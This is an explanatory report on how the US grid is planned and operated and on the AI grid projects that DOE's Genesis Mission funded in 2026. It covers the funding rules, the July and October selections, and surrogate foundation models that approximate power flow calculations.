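# AI tools for the power grid funded by the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission

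## How a power grid is planned and run, and what the Genesis Mission is

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up science and engineering with artificial intelligence. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees 17 national laboratories, leads it. The electric grid is one of its subjects. Since July 2026, DOE has selected teams to build AI software that plans the grid, speeds up studies of new connections and advises control-room operators.

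### The parts of a grid

A grid links power plants to the homes and businesses that use electricity. Generators turn fuel, falling water, wind or sunlight into electric power. Transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, because delivering the same power then takes less current and loses less energy as heat. Near customers, substation transformers lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry the power along individual streets.

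Natural gas supplies about 40% of US electricity in 2026, nuclear plants 18%, coal 16%, wind 11% and solar 8%, according to the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), DOE's statistical agency. The EIA, whose forecasts don't need DOE's approval, expects wind and solar together to reach about 21% in 2027, up from 18% in 2025. Their output depends on the weather, so forecasting becomes a larger part of running a grid as their share rises.

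Utilities own the lines and deliver power to customers, and some own power plants too. A grid operator balances supply and demand across a region and keeps power lines within their limits. For roughly two-thirds of US demand, the grid operator is an independent organisation that owns neither plants nor lines. Examples are PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and ERCOT, which covers most of Texas. Elsewhere, large utilities operate the grid themselves.

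Supply has to match demand at every moment because the grid stores very little electricity. Batteries and pumped-water reservoirs can cover part of demand for a few hours, but generators must produce the rest as it is used. Engineers monitor the balance through the grid's frequency. Large generators across a region spin in step, producing current that completes 60 cycles a second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down as they give up some of their spinning energy to cover the gap, and the frequency falls across the whole region. Small dips happen all the time, and automatic controls correct them within seconds by raising output at other plants. If the frequency falls far enough, protective devices cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, and generators may disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

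### Power flow and contingency analysis

A grid with enough generation can still fail if its lines cannot carry the power. Electricity divides among all the paths open to it rather than following a chosen route. More flows where the impedance (opposition to current) is lower, so a change at one plant alters the load on lines hundreds of miles away. A power flow calculation finds the voltage at every junction and the load on every line, given what each plant produces, what each place consumes and which lines are in service. An overloaded line heats up and sags, sometimes into trees. Voltage outside its proper range damages equipment and, in the worst case, collapses over a wide area.

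In a simple example, three identical lines join points A, B and C in a triangle, and a power plant at A sends 90 megawatts (MW) to a town at C. The direct line opposes the flow half as much as the two-line route through B, so it carries 60 MW and the route through B carries 30 MW. If each line can safely carry 80 MW, none is overloaded.

Now a storm brings down the direct line. All 90 MW shifts to the detour, putting each of its two lines 10 MW over its limit. If they fail too, the town loses power. Contingency analysis identifies such problems in advance by repeating the power flow calculation with one or more pieces of equipment out of service. *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid, Supply Chains* (Medeiros Coad, 2026) describes it as a check on whether the grid stays stable when one component, such as a generator or a transmission line, goes offline.

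US grid operators have to pass that check. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the country's mandatory reliability standards, requires them to run the grid so that losing any single element does not set off further failures. Engineers call this the N-1 rule because a grid with N elements must keep working with N minus 1. In the toy grid, the operator would have to either limit the plant at A to 80 MW beforehand and buy the missing 10 MW from a plant nearer the town, probably at a higher price, or have a very fast remedy ready. Much of the cost of a congested grid comes from leaving line capacity unused on ordinary days in case something breaks.

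The blackout of August 2003 showed the danger of letting the check lapse. It began with the loss of a few lines in Ohio and spread, leaving some 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. For much of that afternoon, the regional grid operator's software for estimating the state of the grid and testing contingencies was not working properly, and the operator's staff did not see how close the system was to failure.

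A computer can do one power flow calculation in a fraction of a second, but a serious study needs a great many of them. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and director of the Genesis Mission, gave an example in Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*. It uses a model of the Texas transmission grid with 2,000 nodes and more than 1,000 places where something new might connect. The study tests each place against 4,000 contingencies, under 10 different patterns of daily demand, at five-minute steps (288 a day). That makes about 11.5 billion calculations, which Gil rounded to 10 billion. He said that conventional methods would need 20 years, which works out to about 16 calculations a second.

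In practice no planner attempts this. Engineers study a few representative hours and the contingencies they know from experience to be worrying, and accept that they may miss something. Big storms add many more cases to check, because they knock out several components at once, and 4,000 elements form nearly 8 million possible pairs and more than 10 billion triples. GridAI, a joint team from DOE's laboratories, is already working on this problem. Medeiros Coad reports that the team hopes AI can analyze multiple outages much faster than current methods, so that utilities can prepare before a storm arrives.

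### From years ahead to the next few seconds

Grid engineers use these calculations on three time scales, and the time available for an answer differs enormously between them.

Grid planners forecast demand for the next decade or more, model the hardest hours they expect (a hot summer afternoon, a freezing winter morning), and run contingency analysis on each. Where a line would overload, they propose a new line or a bigger transformer. A major transmission line can take ten years from proposal to first use, so forecasting too much or too little demand is expensive. Planning also includes interconnection studies, which determine whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect and what upgrades it needs. Planning studies take weeks or months, so an engineer has time to rerun one if the result looks odd.

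By the day before delivery, the equipment can no longer be changed, and the grid operator has to decide which plants to switch on. It decides this early because some coal and gas plants need many hours to start. The operator uses hourly forecasts of the next day's demand, wind and sunshine, along with price offers from plant owners, to compute the cheapest schedule that meets demand, keeps some capacity in reserve and respects the single-loss rule. The software must finish this calculation within a few hours.

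Control-room operation covers the present and the next few minutes. Sensors across the grid report every few seconds. Software combines their readings into an estimate of the grid's condition and reruns contingency analysis on that estimate every few minutes. Plants typically receive new output targets every five minutes. When the analysis shows that a failure would overload a line, an operator has to act, usually by lowering output at one plant and raising it at another. For the most serious limits, the operator has 30 minutes or less. Some events, such as a lightning strike on a line, leave no time for a person to act, so automatic relays disconnect the line in about a tenth of a second.

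A program that is right 99 times in 100 could greatly help a planner, who can check its best suggestions with conventional software. In a control room, the program might give its one wrong answer during an emergency, when operators may not have time to check it.

### Demand is growing again

US electricity consumption barely grew for about fifteen years after the mid-2000s, but it now grows every year. It set its second annual record in a row in 2025, and the EIA expects further records in 2026 and 2027, mainly because of data centres and electrification, according to SEJ's *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027* (2026).

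In October, the EIA forecast that US electricity consumption would rise by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). It expected consumption in the commercial sector, where it counts data centres, to grow faster, by 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. It expected growth in industrial consumption to increase from 0.7% in 2025 to 2.7% in 2027.

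Even two per cent is a lot of electricity in a system this large. EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) reports that the EIA puts generation in 2026 at almost 4,390 billion kilowatt-hours, 2.7% more than in 2025. The increase is about 115 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 13 large nuclear reactors produce running nonstop for a year. EIA forecasters expect growth to slow to 1.2% in 2027.

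The commercial figures do not separate data centres from shops, offices and hospitals. The usual official estimate for data centres alone comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory, which in December 2024 put their share of US electricity use at about 4.4% in 2023 and projected between 6.7% and 12% for 2028. The estimate is now two years old, and the wide range of the projection reflects how hard this demand is to predict.

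The strain on the grid is also more uneven than national averages show, because data centres cluster and a single campus can draw as much power as a city. PJM, whose territory includes the data-centre cluster in northern Virginia, holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. Its auction for 2028/2029 ended 6,831 MW short of the region's reliability requirement, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026). Faster software can at best help new plants connect sooner and help operators get more out of existing lines, but it cannot supply the missing megawatts itself.

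AI adds load to the grid through the data centres that train and run it. Gil told Power Magazine that an older DOE supercomputer used 30 to 50 MW, while data centres are now planned at several gigawatts, and in some cases 10. AI is also a proposed tool for the grid, because much of the work of planning and running a grid is repeated calculations that a trained model might approximate and paperwork that a language model might check.

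### The executive order and the shared platform

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by signing Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of the order, compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Secretary of Energy carries out the Mission within DOE, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership and brings in other agencies. The order provided no funding, and its main instructions depend on money that Congress appropriates.

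The Mission's best-known aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. DOE stated this aim in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), but it is not in the order. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, lists it among the goals that officials added during the first year. It is unclear how anyone would measure it. When Power Magazine asked Gil what success would look like, he spoke of 50 to 100 breakthroughs within three to five years on the scale of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. Counting breakthroughs is different from measuring productivity, and neither has much to do with whether transmission lines get built.

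Most of the order concerns a shared computing system, the American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to give researchers supercomputers, AI models, scientific datasets and links to automated laboratories in one place. The order gave DOE 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one national problem. DOE first demonstrated the platform publicly in July, in a pre-recorded presentation. *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a gateway to leading commercial AI models, agents that run simulations, datasets from the national laboratories and a single login for partner institutions.

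Behind that login stand several separate efforts. The ALCF's *Genesis Mission* page, from the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, describes two of them. The American Science Cloud connects DOE's computers, experimental facilities and data, and a consortium called ModCon develops AI models and tools for the laboratories to share. The think tank IFP counted $320 million in awards for the platform by mid-2026. New hardware is arriving too. Lux, the Mission's first AI supercomputer, is running at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). (DOE's recent documents write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where the order wrote "AI".)

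Grid researchers can use these resources to train models that imitate power flow calculations. To train one, a team first has to run an enormous number of real calculations, and few utilities or university groups own a computer that can do this. Ben Kroposki, who leads the GridAI work at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, told Medeiros Coad that with a common platform, the laboratories would not each have to build their own modelling infrastructure.

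### The grid among the 26 challenges

The order also gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 problems of national importance that AI might help solve. DOE published a list of 26 problems on 12 February 2026. They range from fusion energy and quantum algorithms to nuclear waste and the design of warhead materials. The one relevant to this report is "Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy".

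The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* devotes one page to the grid. Demand from data centres, factories and electrification is rising faster than the grid can easily absorb, and AI is meant to speed up work in planning, interconnection, operations and security. The page includes numerical targets for speed, cost and reliability. A separate challenge covers data centres, including ways for them to adjust their power use to suit the grid.

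In July 2026 the White House extended the programme to more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). It kept the grid challenge under its old name but added "digital twins", computer models that mirror a particular physical system. By late November the Department of Energy's list had grown to 33 challenges.

Such a long list of challenges may not help. IFP pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, and urged DOE to choose a handful of priorities with measurable results. It also found that the challenges draw largely on work already under way at the laboratories. The grid challenge, for example, draws largely on modelling at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Building on existing work is not a serious fault in a field where tools need years of testing, but it means that some of what the Mission delivers would probably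 have come anyway.

IFP nonetheless named the electrical grid as an example of a problem where the federal government can make a particular contribution, because the work needs national coordination. DOE similarly argues that utilities hold the data AI models need, but tolerate little risk, have limited means to develop new technology and focus mainly on their own regions. DOE can offer supercomputers and places to test new tools without the risk of cutting off anyone's power, such as Idaho National Laboratory's test range for critical infrastructure. Utilities have good reason to be cautious, because they are held responsible if a new tool fails and causes a blackout, even if they received a federal grant.

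## How the grid projects were selected and paid for

DOE chose its first Genesis Mission grid projects through a single competition that also covered fusion, quantum computing, biotechnology and many other fields. It opened the competition on 17 March 2026 with a Request for Applications (RFA) and expected to spend $293.76 million in all. Four months later it selected 278 projects. Nine have titles about the grid, and their awards probably total between $4.5 million and $6.75 million.

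### Two sizes of award

DOE offered two sizes of award in the RFA (DE-FOA-0003612). Phase I pays a small team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. Phase II pays a large team several times as much each year for three years. DOE expected most of the 2026 awards to be Phase I.

A Phase I team has to build a working example of a research method that uses AI and measure whether it works better than the existing method. DOE let applicants propose their own measures, such as speed, predictive accuracy, or how performance improves with more data. A grid team might train a surrogate model, which approximates a slow simulation, on one utility's network. The team could then report how much faster the model runs than conventional power flow software and how often it misses an overload. At this stage DOE wants evidence that an approach deserves more money and doesn't expect a finished product.

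The largest Phase I award is $750,000, which covers the whole team, including overheads. A scientist at a national laboratory can cost several hundred thousand dollars a year with overheads, so that award pays for perhaps two or three full-time people for nine months.

DOE at first described Phase II awards as three to five times the size of a Phase I award, or $3.75 million at most. On 10 April it corrected this by adding "per year". DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), last updated on 27 April, gives the resulting range. Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months are equivalent to about $667,000 to $1 million a year. Three times the lower figure is $2 million a year and five times the higher is $5 million a year, so Phase II awards run from about $6 million to $15 million over three years. DOE also allowed budgets outside this range where the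 work justified them.

The same amendment closed 12 of the competition's focus areas to Phase II applications in 2026. None of the 12 was in the grid topic, so a grid team that already had strong results could skip Phase I and apply for the larger Phase II award. Later in April, DOE urged each team to send one application through its lead institution instead of one from each partner. It also moved the Phase I deadline from 28 April to 1 May.

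### The review between the phases

Six months into a Phase I project, DOE decides whether the team may advance, though a team can ask for up to three more months before this review. Passing makes a team eligible for Phase II, but DOE expects to choose only a small fraction of Phase I teams, and the other projects will end. Teams can merge, drop members or bring in new ones before they apply, so two grid teams with overlapping work could submit a joint Phase II application.

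Phase I teams have until 17 December 2026 to apply for a Phase II award, a deadline that the April amendments did not change. DOE told applicants to budget for a 1 July start, but it did not announce its selections until 22 July, and it still had to negotiate each agreement after that. Even a team that started on 22 July would be less than five months into its project at the deadline, and its six-month review would fall in late January. Teams therefore have to apply for the larger award before DOE has decided whether they may advance, and with little more than half their results. DOE seems to have planned for this overlap, because the RFA describes the Phase II proposal as part of the review process.

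The RFA stays open after the deadline, although DOE may decline late applications without reviewing them. DOE also plans a second competition in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Congress's appropriations will determine whether that round has money for grid projects.

### Teams, companies and contracts

DOE required every Phase I team to include at least two of three kinds of institution: a national laboratory or scientific user facility, a company, and a university or nonprofit. It required every Phase II team to include both a laboratory and a company. An unfunded partner could count towards these requirements if it contributed ideas to the work. An institution could lead only one application in each focus area, and a principal investigator could lead only one in the competition.

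Companies could join the teams, but DOE expected all the companies on a team to receive a combined share of up to 20% of the requested budget, or $100,000 to $150,000 in a Phase I project. An investor-owned utility counts as a company, so it would share that amount with any software or equipment firm on the team. The payment is too small to give a large utility much reason to take part. It would probably value early access to the tool, or influence over its design, more than the money.

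DOE is making the awards under its "other transaction" authority, which lets it make agreements that are exempt from many of the standard rules for federal grants. Under some agreements, DOE reimburses a team's costs, as it would with a research grant. Under others, it pays when the team reaches agreed milestones, so it can stop paying for a tool that isn't working. National laboratories receive their share through their existing contracts with DOE.

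### What DOE asked of grid teams

Topic 16 of the competition corresponds to the Genesis Mission's grid challenge and has the same name. Four parts of DOE participate, and the Office of Electricity, which handles grid research, leads in most areas. The topic has three focus areas.

Grid Modeling and Analysis is for planning tools. DOE was particularly interested in two kinds. One is a grid foundation model, a large neural network trained on many kinds of grid data, including network layouts, operating records, market prices and past events. The other is an AI copilot that sets up, runs and interprets studies in conventional power flow software. DOE also asked for a rigorous statistical account of how uncertain the results are.

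Grid Operations Optimization is for tools that help control-room staff. The tools should use live data from the grid and its control networks to spot problems and recommend actions, such as changing the output of particular plants. DOE wanted operators to be able to understand and check each recommendation, which suggests it had decision support in mind more than automatic control.

Uncertainty Quantification is more basic research. Teams study where the errors in grid models come from and whether AI makes them larger or smaller. In one of DOE's examples, utilities protect their privacy by training a shared model without pooling their raw data. Adding random noise protects the data further but may make the model's answers less certain.

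The grid challenge includes interconnection, but none of the three focus areas is specifically about interconnection studies. A team working on such studies would have had to apply under the broader heading of modelling and analysis.

For the first two of these areas, planning tools and control-room tools, DOE also requires that at least 20% of the effort go into a demonstration. The team must include an American electricity organisation that can supply real data, such as a utility, a rural cooperative, a regional grid operator or a company that owns power lines. Neither requirement applies to Uncertainty Quantification. The requirements are sensible, because success on an artificial test network is weak evidence that a model will work on a real one. But nine months is a short time to obtain a utility's data, build a tool and demonstrate it.

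The demonstration also raises the team's costs. Under the RFA, companies pay at least 20% of the cost of their own research and development and half the cost of demonstrations. DOE later clarified that the 50% share for demonstrations applies to every type of organisation, though the RFA exempts national laboratories from cost sharing.

Suppose a university leads an $800,000 grid project and spends $160,000 of it, the minimum 20%, on a demonstration. At least $80,000 has to come from non-federal sources. If a software company on the team also does $100,000 of research, it has to cover $20,000 of that. DOE pays the remaining $700,000. Partners can contribute staff time, services or equipment instead of cash, so a utility might meet much of the requirement by assigning its own engineers to the project.

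### The targets

For the grid topic, DOE aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve electricity cost and reliability by at least 10%. It did not specify which decisions or what baseline it meant, and the choice makes a large difference. Gil's 20-year Texas study would still take a year at 20 times the speed and about ten weeks at 100 times, while a control room's routine contingency analysis would finish in seconds at either speed.

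The speed target is plausible for individual calculations, because a trained neural network can produce an approximate answer far faster than a conventional solver. It is much harder to meet for a whole decision, which also involves collecting data, checking results and consulting others. If an engineer spends only one day of a 30-day study waiting for a computer, making the computer 100 times faster saves about a day.

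The cost target is even more ambitious. Americans spend more than $500 billion a year on electricity, so a 10% saving would exceed $50 billion a year. Much of a typical bill pays for fuel, power plants and wires that already exist, and better software can reduce only part of that. The reliability target has a similar problem. Most power cuts start on local distribution lines, often when a storm or a falling tree damages them, and a faster study of the transmission network would not prevent those. No nine-month project could show a 10% improvement in cost or reliability. DOE did not make the targets a condition of any single award, so they are best read as its hopes for the whole field.

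### The July selections

On 22 July 2026, DOE announced the 278 projects it had selected. According to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), the competition drew more applications than any other funding call in the department's history. National laboratories lead 87 of the projects, universities 168, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. Although companies lead few projects, 157 of them belong to at least one team, compared with 142 universities.

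In by far the largest project, DOE plans to spend $60 million over three years on AI for designing, building and running nuclear facilities. That is four times the top of the usual Phase II range. In the announcement, DOE highlighted nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and fusion, but not the grid.

DOE (2026) published the title, lead institution and principal investigator of every project, but no descriptions, topics or award amounts. Nine titles concern the electric grid. The purposes of these projects given below are inferred from their titles alone, except for Arizona State's project, which the university has also described publicly.

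| Project | Leader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| From Static to Adaptive Grids: Autonomous Topology Control at Scale | Babak Badnava, Siemens Energy | Relieve overloaded lines by automatically changing how the network is connected |
| A Physically-Informed Neural Network for Power-grid Resilience to Extreme Wind Events | Sean Bailey, University of Kentucky | Help the grid withstand extreme winds |
| Dispatchable Data Centers: AI-Driven Workload Flexibility for Grid-Aware Load Shaping | Rohan Basu Roy, University of Utah | Shift data centres' computing work to suit the grid |
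| Accelerating Electromagnetic Transient Analysis (shortened title) | Marcelo Elizondo, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Speed up simulations of very brief electrical disturbances as demand grows |
| AI-powered frameworks to enhance grid resilience under high-dimensional uncertainties | Karen Fisher-Vanden, Arizona State University | Test infrastructure plans against many possible futures |
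| Adversarial Robustness and Resilience of AI Models in Power Grids (shortened title) | Qinghua Li, University of Arkansas | Protect the grid's AI models from inputs designed to mislead them |
| GRID OPS AI: Scaling Grid Operations with Distributionally Robust, Physics Informed, Safe AI | Hamid Pouya, Oklahoma State University | Help operate the grid safely even when forecasts are wrong |
| Scalable Agentic Grid Engine for Distribution Systems (SAGE-DS) | Jeff Smith, Electric Power Research Institute | Use AI agents in work on local distribution networks |
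| AURORA-AI: Alaska Utility Resilience & Optimization using Real-time AI | Richard Wies, University of Alaska Fairbanks | Help Alaskan utilities run their grids in real time |

Universities lead six of the nine grid projects. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, leads one, and a national laboratory and a company lead one each. The count excludes Johns Hopkins University's work on cooling data centres and Stony Brook University's on power-electronics modules because neither is about planning or running a grid, though a looser definition might include them.

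DOE has not published amounts for individual grid projects. If all nine are Phase I awards, they total $4.5 million to $6.75 million. That is about 2% of the money DOE expected to spend, for 3% of the projects, and roughly a tenth of the nuclear award. The Phase I assumption is fairly safe. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) describes its 12 projects as Phase I awards, and its list of partner projects includes the one in Alaska. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) includes the Kentucky and Arkansas projects, on which Brookhaven is a partner. Nothing in the July announcement suggests that any of the other six is larger.

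Not all nine projects came through the grid topic. An August summary by DOE's Biological and Environmental Research program lists the Arizona State project under Uncertainty Quantification, but the Kentucky project under a separate topic on the flow of air and other fluids. That topic's targets include design cycles five to ten times faster. The Arkansas project may also have come through another topic, since several other projects on the July list defend AI systems against deliberate attack and the RFA had separate topics for needs common to the whole Genesis Mission.

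Only two focus areas required a partner from the electricity sector. Arizona State lists Pennsylvania State University, the University of California San Diego, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory as partners, and Kentucky lists Brookhaven and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Neither lists a utility or grid operator. Both teams can begin their research with weather records and simulations, but they will eventually need a utility if their models are to affect what anyone builds.

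Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, says the funded tools manage grid operations, speed up interconnection studies and support operators in real time. The project titles support the first and last of these claims better than the second, since none mentions interconnection studies. The Pacific Northwest project comes closest, because engineers may need to simulate brief disturbances before they let a large data centre connect.

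### From selection to signed agreement

Selection allowed a project team to start negotiating with DOE but did not commit DOE to pay anything. During negotiations, DOE and the team settle the budget, each partner's share of the costs and the terms of payment. In its July announcement, DOE reserved the right to cancel negotiations and withdraw a selection "for any reason". A project on the July list could therefore shrink or be dropped before it starts.

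The winners' own announcements do not reliably show which agreements DOE has signed. ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) came out on 22 July, the day DOE announced the selections. In August, DOE still warned in its summary of the biological and environmental projects, which included the Arizona State and Kentucky projects, that selection was not a commitment to fund. By October, DOE was counting the July projects as part of its first-year group, which suggests that most had got through negotiations. But inclusion in that group does not mean a project has a signed agreement, and it remains unclear how many of the nine grid teams have one.

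The delay takes time from a short schedule. If a team signed in October, a nine-month project would run until July 2027, and its six-month review would fall in April. Some teams may have started earlier at their own expense.

### The October awards

On 8 October, DOE announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more Phase I projects, bringing the total to 297. The Phase II awards average just over $13 million, near the top of the expected range. At least nine of the 12 are unrelated to the grid. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes work on a fusion machine, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth separation, enzymes, rugged microchips, particle accelerators and quantum computing. At least one new Phase I project is also unrelated to the grid. It is a catalysis project at SLAC National Accelerator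 Laboratory in California, which appears on Brookhaven's updated list but was not among the July selections.

The 278 projects from July and the 18 from October make 296, one short of the published total, so DOE must have added one more in between. It was most likely the grid foundation model led by Brookhaven, which DOE funded around the start of September. Brookhaven leads no grid project on the Phase I list, so it probably used the option to apply directly for Phase II. If so, the grid topic did produce one of the large awards, though DOE announced it separately from the October group.

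### What the headline totals cover

Three sums in news about the Genesis Mission are easy to confuse. One of them, $293.76 million, is DOE's own money for the competition. DOE's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) used the rounded figure in March. When DOE announced the selections in July, MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* correctly described it as the research funding available.

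The $5 billion is the White House's total for commitments across the federal government. GovConWire, a news site about government contracting, lists DOE's 278 projects next to a $380 million investment by the National Science Foundation, which suggests that the DOE competition is a small part of the total. The 278 projects cannot be worth $5 billion, because they would total about $268 million if 277 of them received the Phase I maximum and the nuclear project received its $60 million.

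The remaining figure, more than $800 million, comes from outside the government's budget. DOE's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces More Than $800 Million in Partner Commitments* (2026) describes pledges made through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which joins DOE's laboratories with 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations. Some of this is direct funding, but much of it is computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services and expertise. The non-cash pledges are hard to value because a company can price its own computing credits at rates few large customers pay. In a headline, New Mexico State University nonetheless described its selection as part of an "$800 million DOE Genesis Mission".

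A grid team may still benefit from these pledges, because DOE promised the selected teams access to the Genesis Mission's shared platform. Without that access, the computing needed to train a surrogate model could use up a large part of a $750,000 budget. The platform can't supply a utility's time and data, so the teams have to arrange those themselves.

The July and October projects together come to between $361 million and $431 million, even without the Brookhaven award, so the original $293.76 million will not cover everything. DOE had described that original sum as money from current and earlier budgets, and warned that later funding would depend on Congress. It can spread a three-year award over several budgets, so it probably expects future appropriations to pay for part of the Phase II work. The nine small grid teams will be asking for Phase II money from those same budgets.

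## Foundation models that approximate grid physics

The Genesis Mission's largest grid award, $14.2 million over three years, pays for a grid foundation model led by Brookhaven National Laboratory. The nine smaller grid projects together probably receive at most half as much. A grid foundation model estimates the result of a power flow calculation instead of working through it. The main argument for such a model is speed, so its value depends on how slow the conventional calculation is and how much accuracy is lost by using the model instead.

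### The power flow equations

Engineers call each junction in a grid a bus. Four quantities describe bus i:

- Vᵢ is the size of its voltage.
- θᵢ is its voltage angle, which measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus.
- Pᵢ is the active power it feeds into the grid, meaning generation minus consumption. Active power does useful work.
- Qᵢ is the reactive power it feeds in. Reactive power swings back and forth between source and load without doing useful work, but the grid needs it to hold voltages up.

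Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025), in *PFΔ*, give the two equations that link these quantities at every bus:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

Here θᵢⱼ is θᵢ − θⱼ, and the sum Σⱼ runs over all buses, including i itself. Gᵢⱼ mainly reflects the resistance of the lines, which turns energy into heat, and Bᵢⱼ reflects their reactance, the opposition to current that comes from the magnetic field around a line. Both are zero where no line joins two buses directly. In words, the power a bus feeds in must equal the power that leaves it along its lines.

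An engineer knows two of the four quantities at each bus and has to find the other two. At a load bus, customers' demand sets P and Q. At a generator bus, the plant's settings fix P and V. One generator bus, the slack bus, has a fixed voltage and angle, and its output covers whatever the lines lose as heat.

The sines, cosines and products of voltages make the equations nonlinear, so no formula gives the answer directly. A common shortcut, the DC approximation, assumes that every voltage has its normal value, ignores losses and reactive power, and treats the flow on a line as proportional to the angle between its ends. A computer can solve the resulting linear equations in one step, but they give no voltages. Most tests of neural networks use this shortcut as the minimum standard, because a less accurate network is of little use.

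### How a solver finds the answer, and why it can fail

The standard exact method, Newton-Raphson, starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly. Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian*, write each correction as

J(x) Δx = −f(x)

where x is the list of unknown voltages and angles, and f(x) lists the mismatches, the amounts by which each bus is out of balance under the current guess. J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each mismatch changes when each unknown changes slightly. The solver finds Δx, adds it to x, and repeats until the mismatches almost vanish.

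Suppose a single line without losses connects a power plant to a town. Equipment holds the voltage steady at both ends, and the line can deliver at most 200 MW. The first equation then simplifies to P = 200 sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two ends. The town needs 100 MW. At a first guess of θ = 0, the line delivers nothing, so the mismatch is 100 MW. The slope there is 200 MW per radian, so the solver raises the angle by half a radian, which brings the delivered power to 95.9 MW. A second correction brings it to 99.97 MW, and a third to within about a watt of 100 MW, at an angle of 30 degrees.

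As demand rises towards 200 MW, the slope at the solution shrinks towards zero, and the solver comes close to dividing by zero. In mathematical terms, the Jacobian becomes singular. If the town needs 210 MW, no angle satisfies the equation, and the guesses jump around without settling. A real grid also has a limit beyond which it cannot carry more load, and Rivera and colleagues note that solvers often struggle just short of it.

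A solver can also fail because its first guess was poor, or it can settle on the wrong solution. In the example, the wrong solution is 150 degrees, where the line also delivers 100 MW but no grid could run stably. When Newton-Raphson fails, an engineer can't immediately tell whether the problem is in the grid or only in the calculation, but can at least see that the method failed.

A grid with 10,000 buses has nearly 20,000 unknowns, and every correction means solving that many equations together. One run is still quick, but repeated runs take longer when the computer also has to choose each plant's output. This larger problem, called optimal power flow, is to find the cheapest generation that meets demand without breaking any limit. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long this takes on a 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. A standard solver took 24 seconds at normal load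 and 83 seconds with the load raised by less than 10%.

### Building a grid foundation model

A surrogate model skips the corrections and estimates the unknown quantities from the known ones in a single pass, which suits the graphics processors (GPUs) that run other neural networks. Early surrogates each worked for one grid, but a grid foundation model is supposed to work for many. GENCO, which researchers at IBM, Hydro-Québec and several other institutions released in August 2026, is a good example of how to build one. It is part of GridFM, the open-source effort behind the Brookhaven award.

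The first step is to represent the grid as a graph, a set of points and connections. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) uses buses and generators as the points, and each connection between buses includes the line's electrical properties and limits. At every layer of the neural network, each bus combines information from its neighbours, giving some lines more weight than others. The same network can therefore process a grid of any size or shape, although its answers are not guaranteed to be good.

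Utilities rarely publish detailed operating data, so the team generates training cases with a program called gridfm-datakit. The program starts from a test grid and scales total demand to follow a real record, such as hourly demand in Texas in 2025. It then randomly varies demand at each bus, takes lines or generators out of service, alters the lines' electrical properties and reshuffles the generators' costs. A conventional solver computes the correct answer for every case. Generating about 200,000 power flow cases for a 118-bus grid took under 20 minutes on 20 processor cores. The same number of optimal power flow cases for a 10,000-bus grid took 3,628 core-hours, or about a week on those 20 cores.

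The network then learns by filling in blanks. *Accelerating Quasi-Static Time Series Simulations with Foundation Models* (2024), an early GridFM paper, starts with a solved case, hides some of the four values at each bus, and trains the network to restore them. If the hidden values are the ones a solver would compute, restoring them amounts to solving the power flow equations. Hiding other values produces other tasks. GENCO also handles optimal power flow and state estimation, which works out the condition of a grid from incomplete and noisy measurements.

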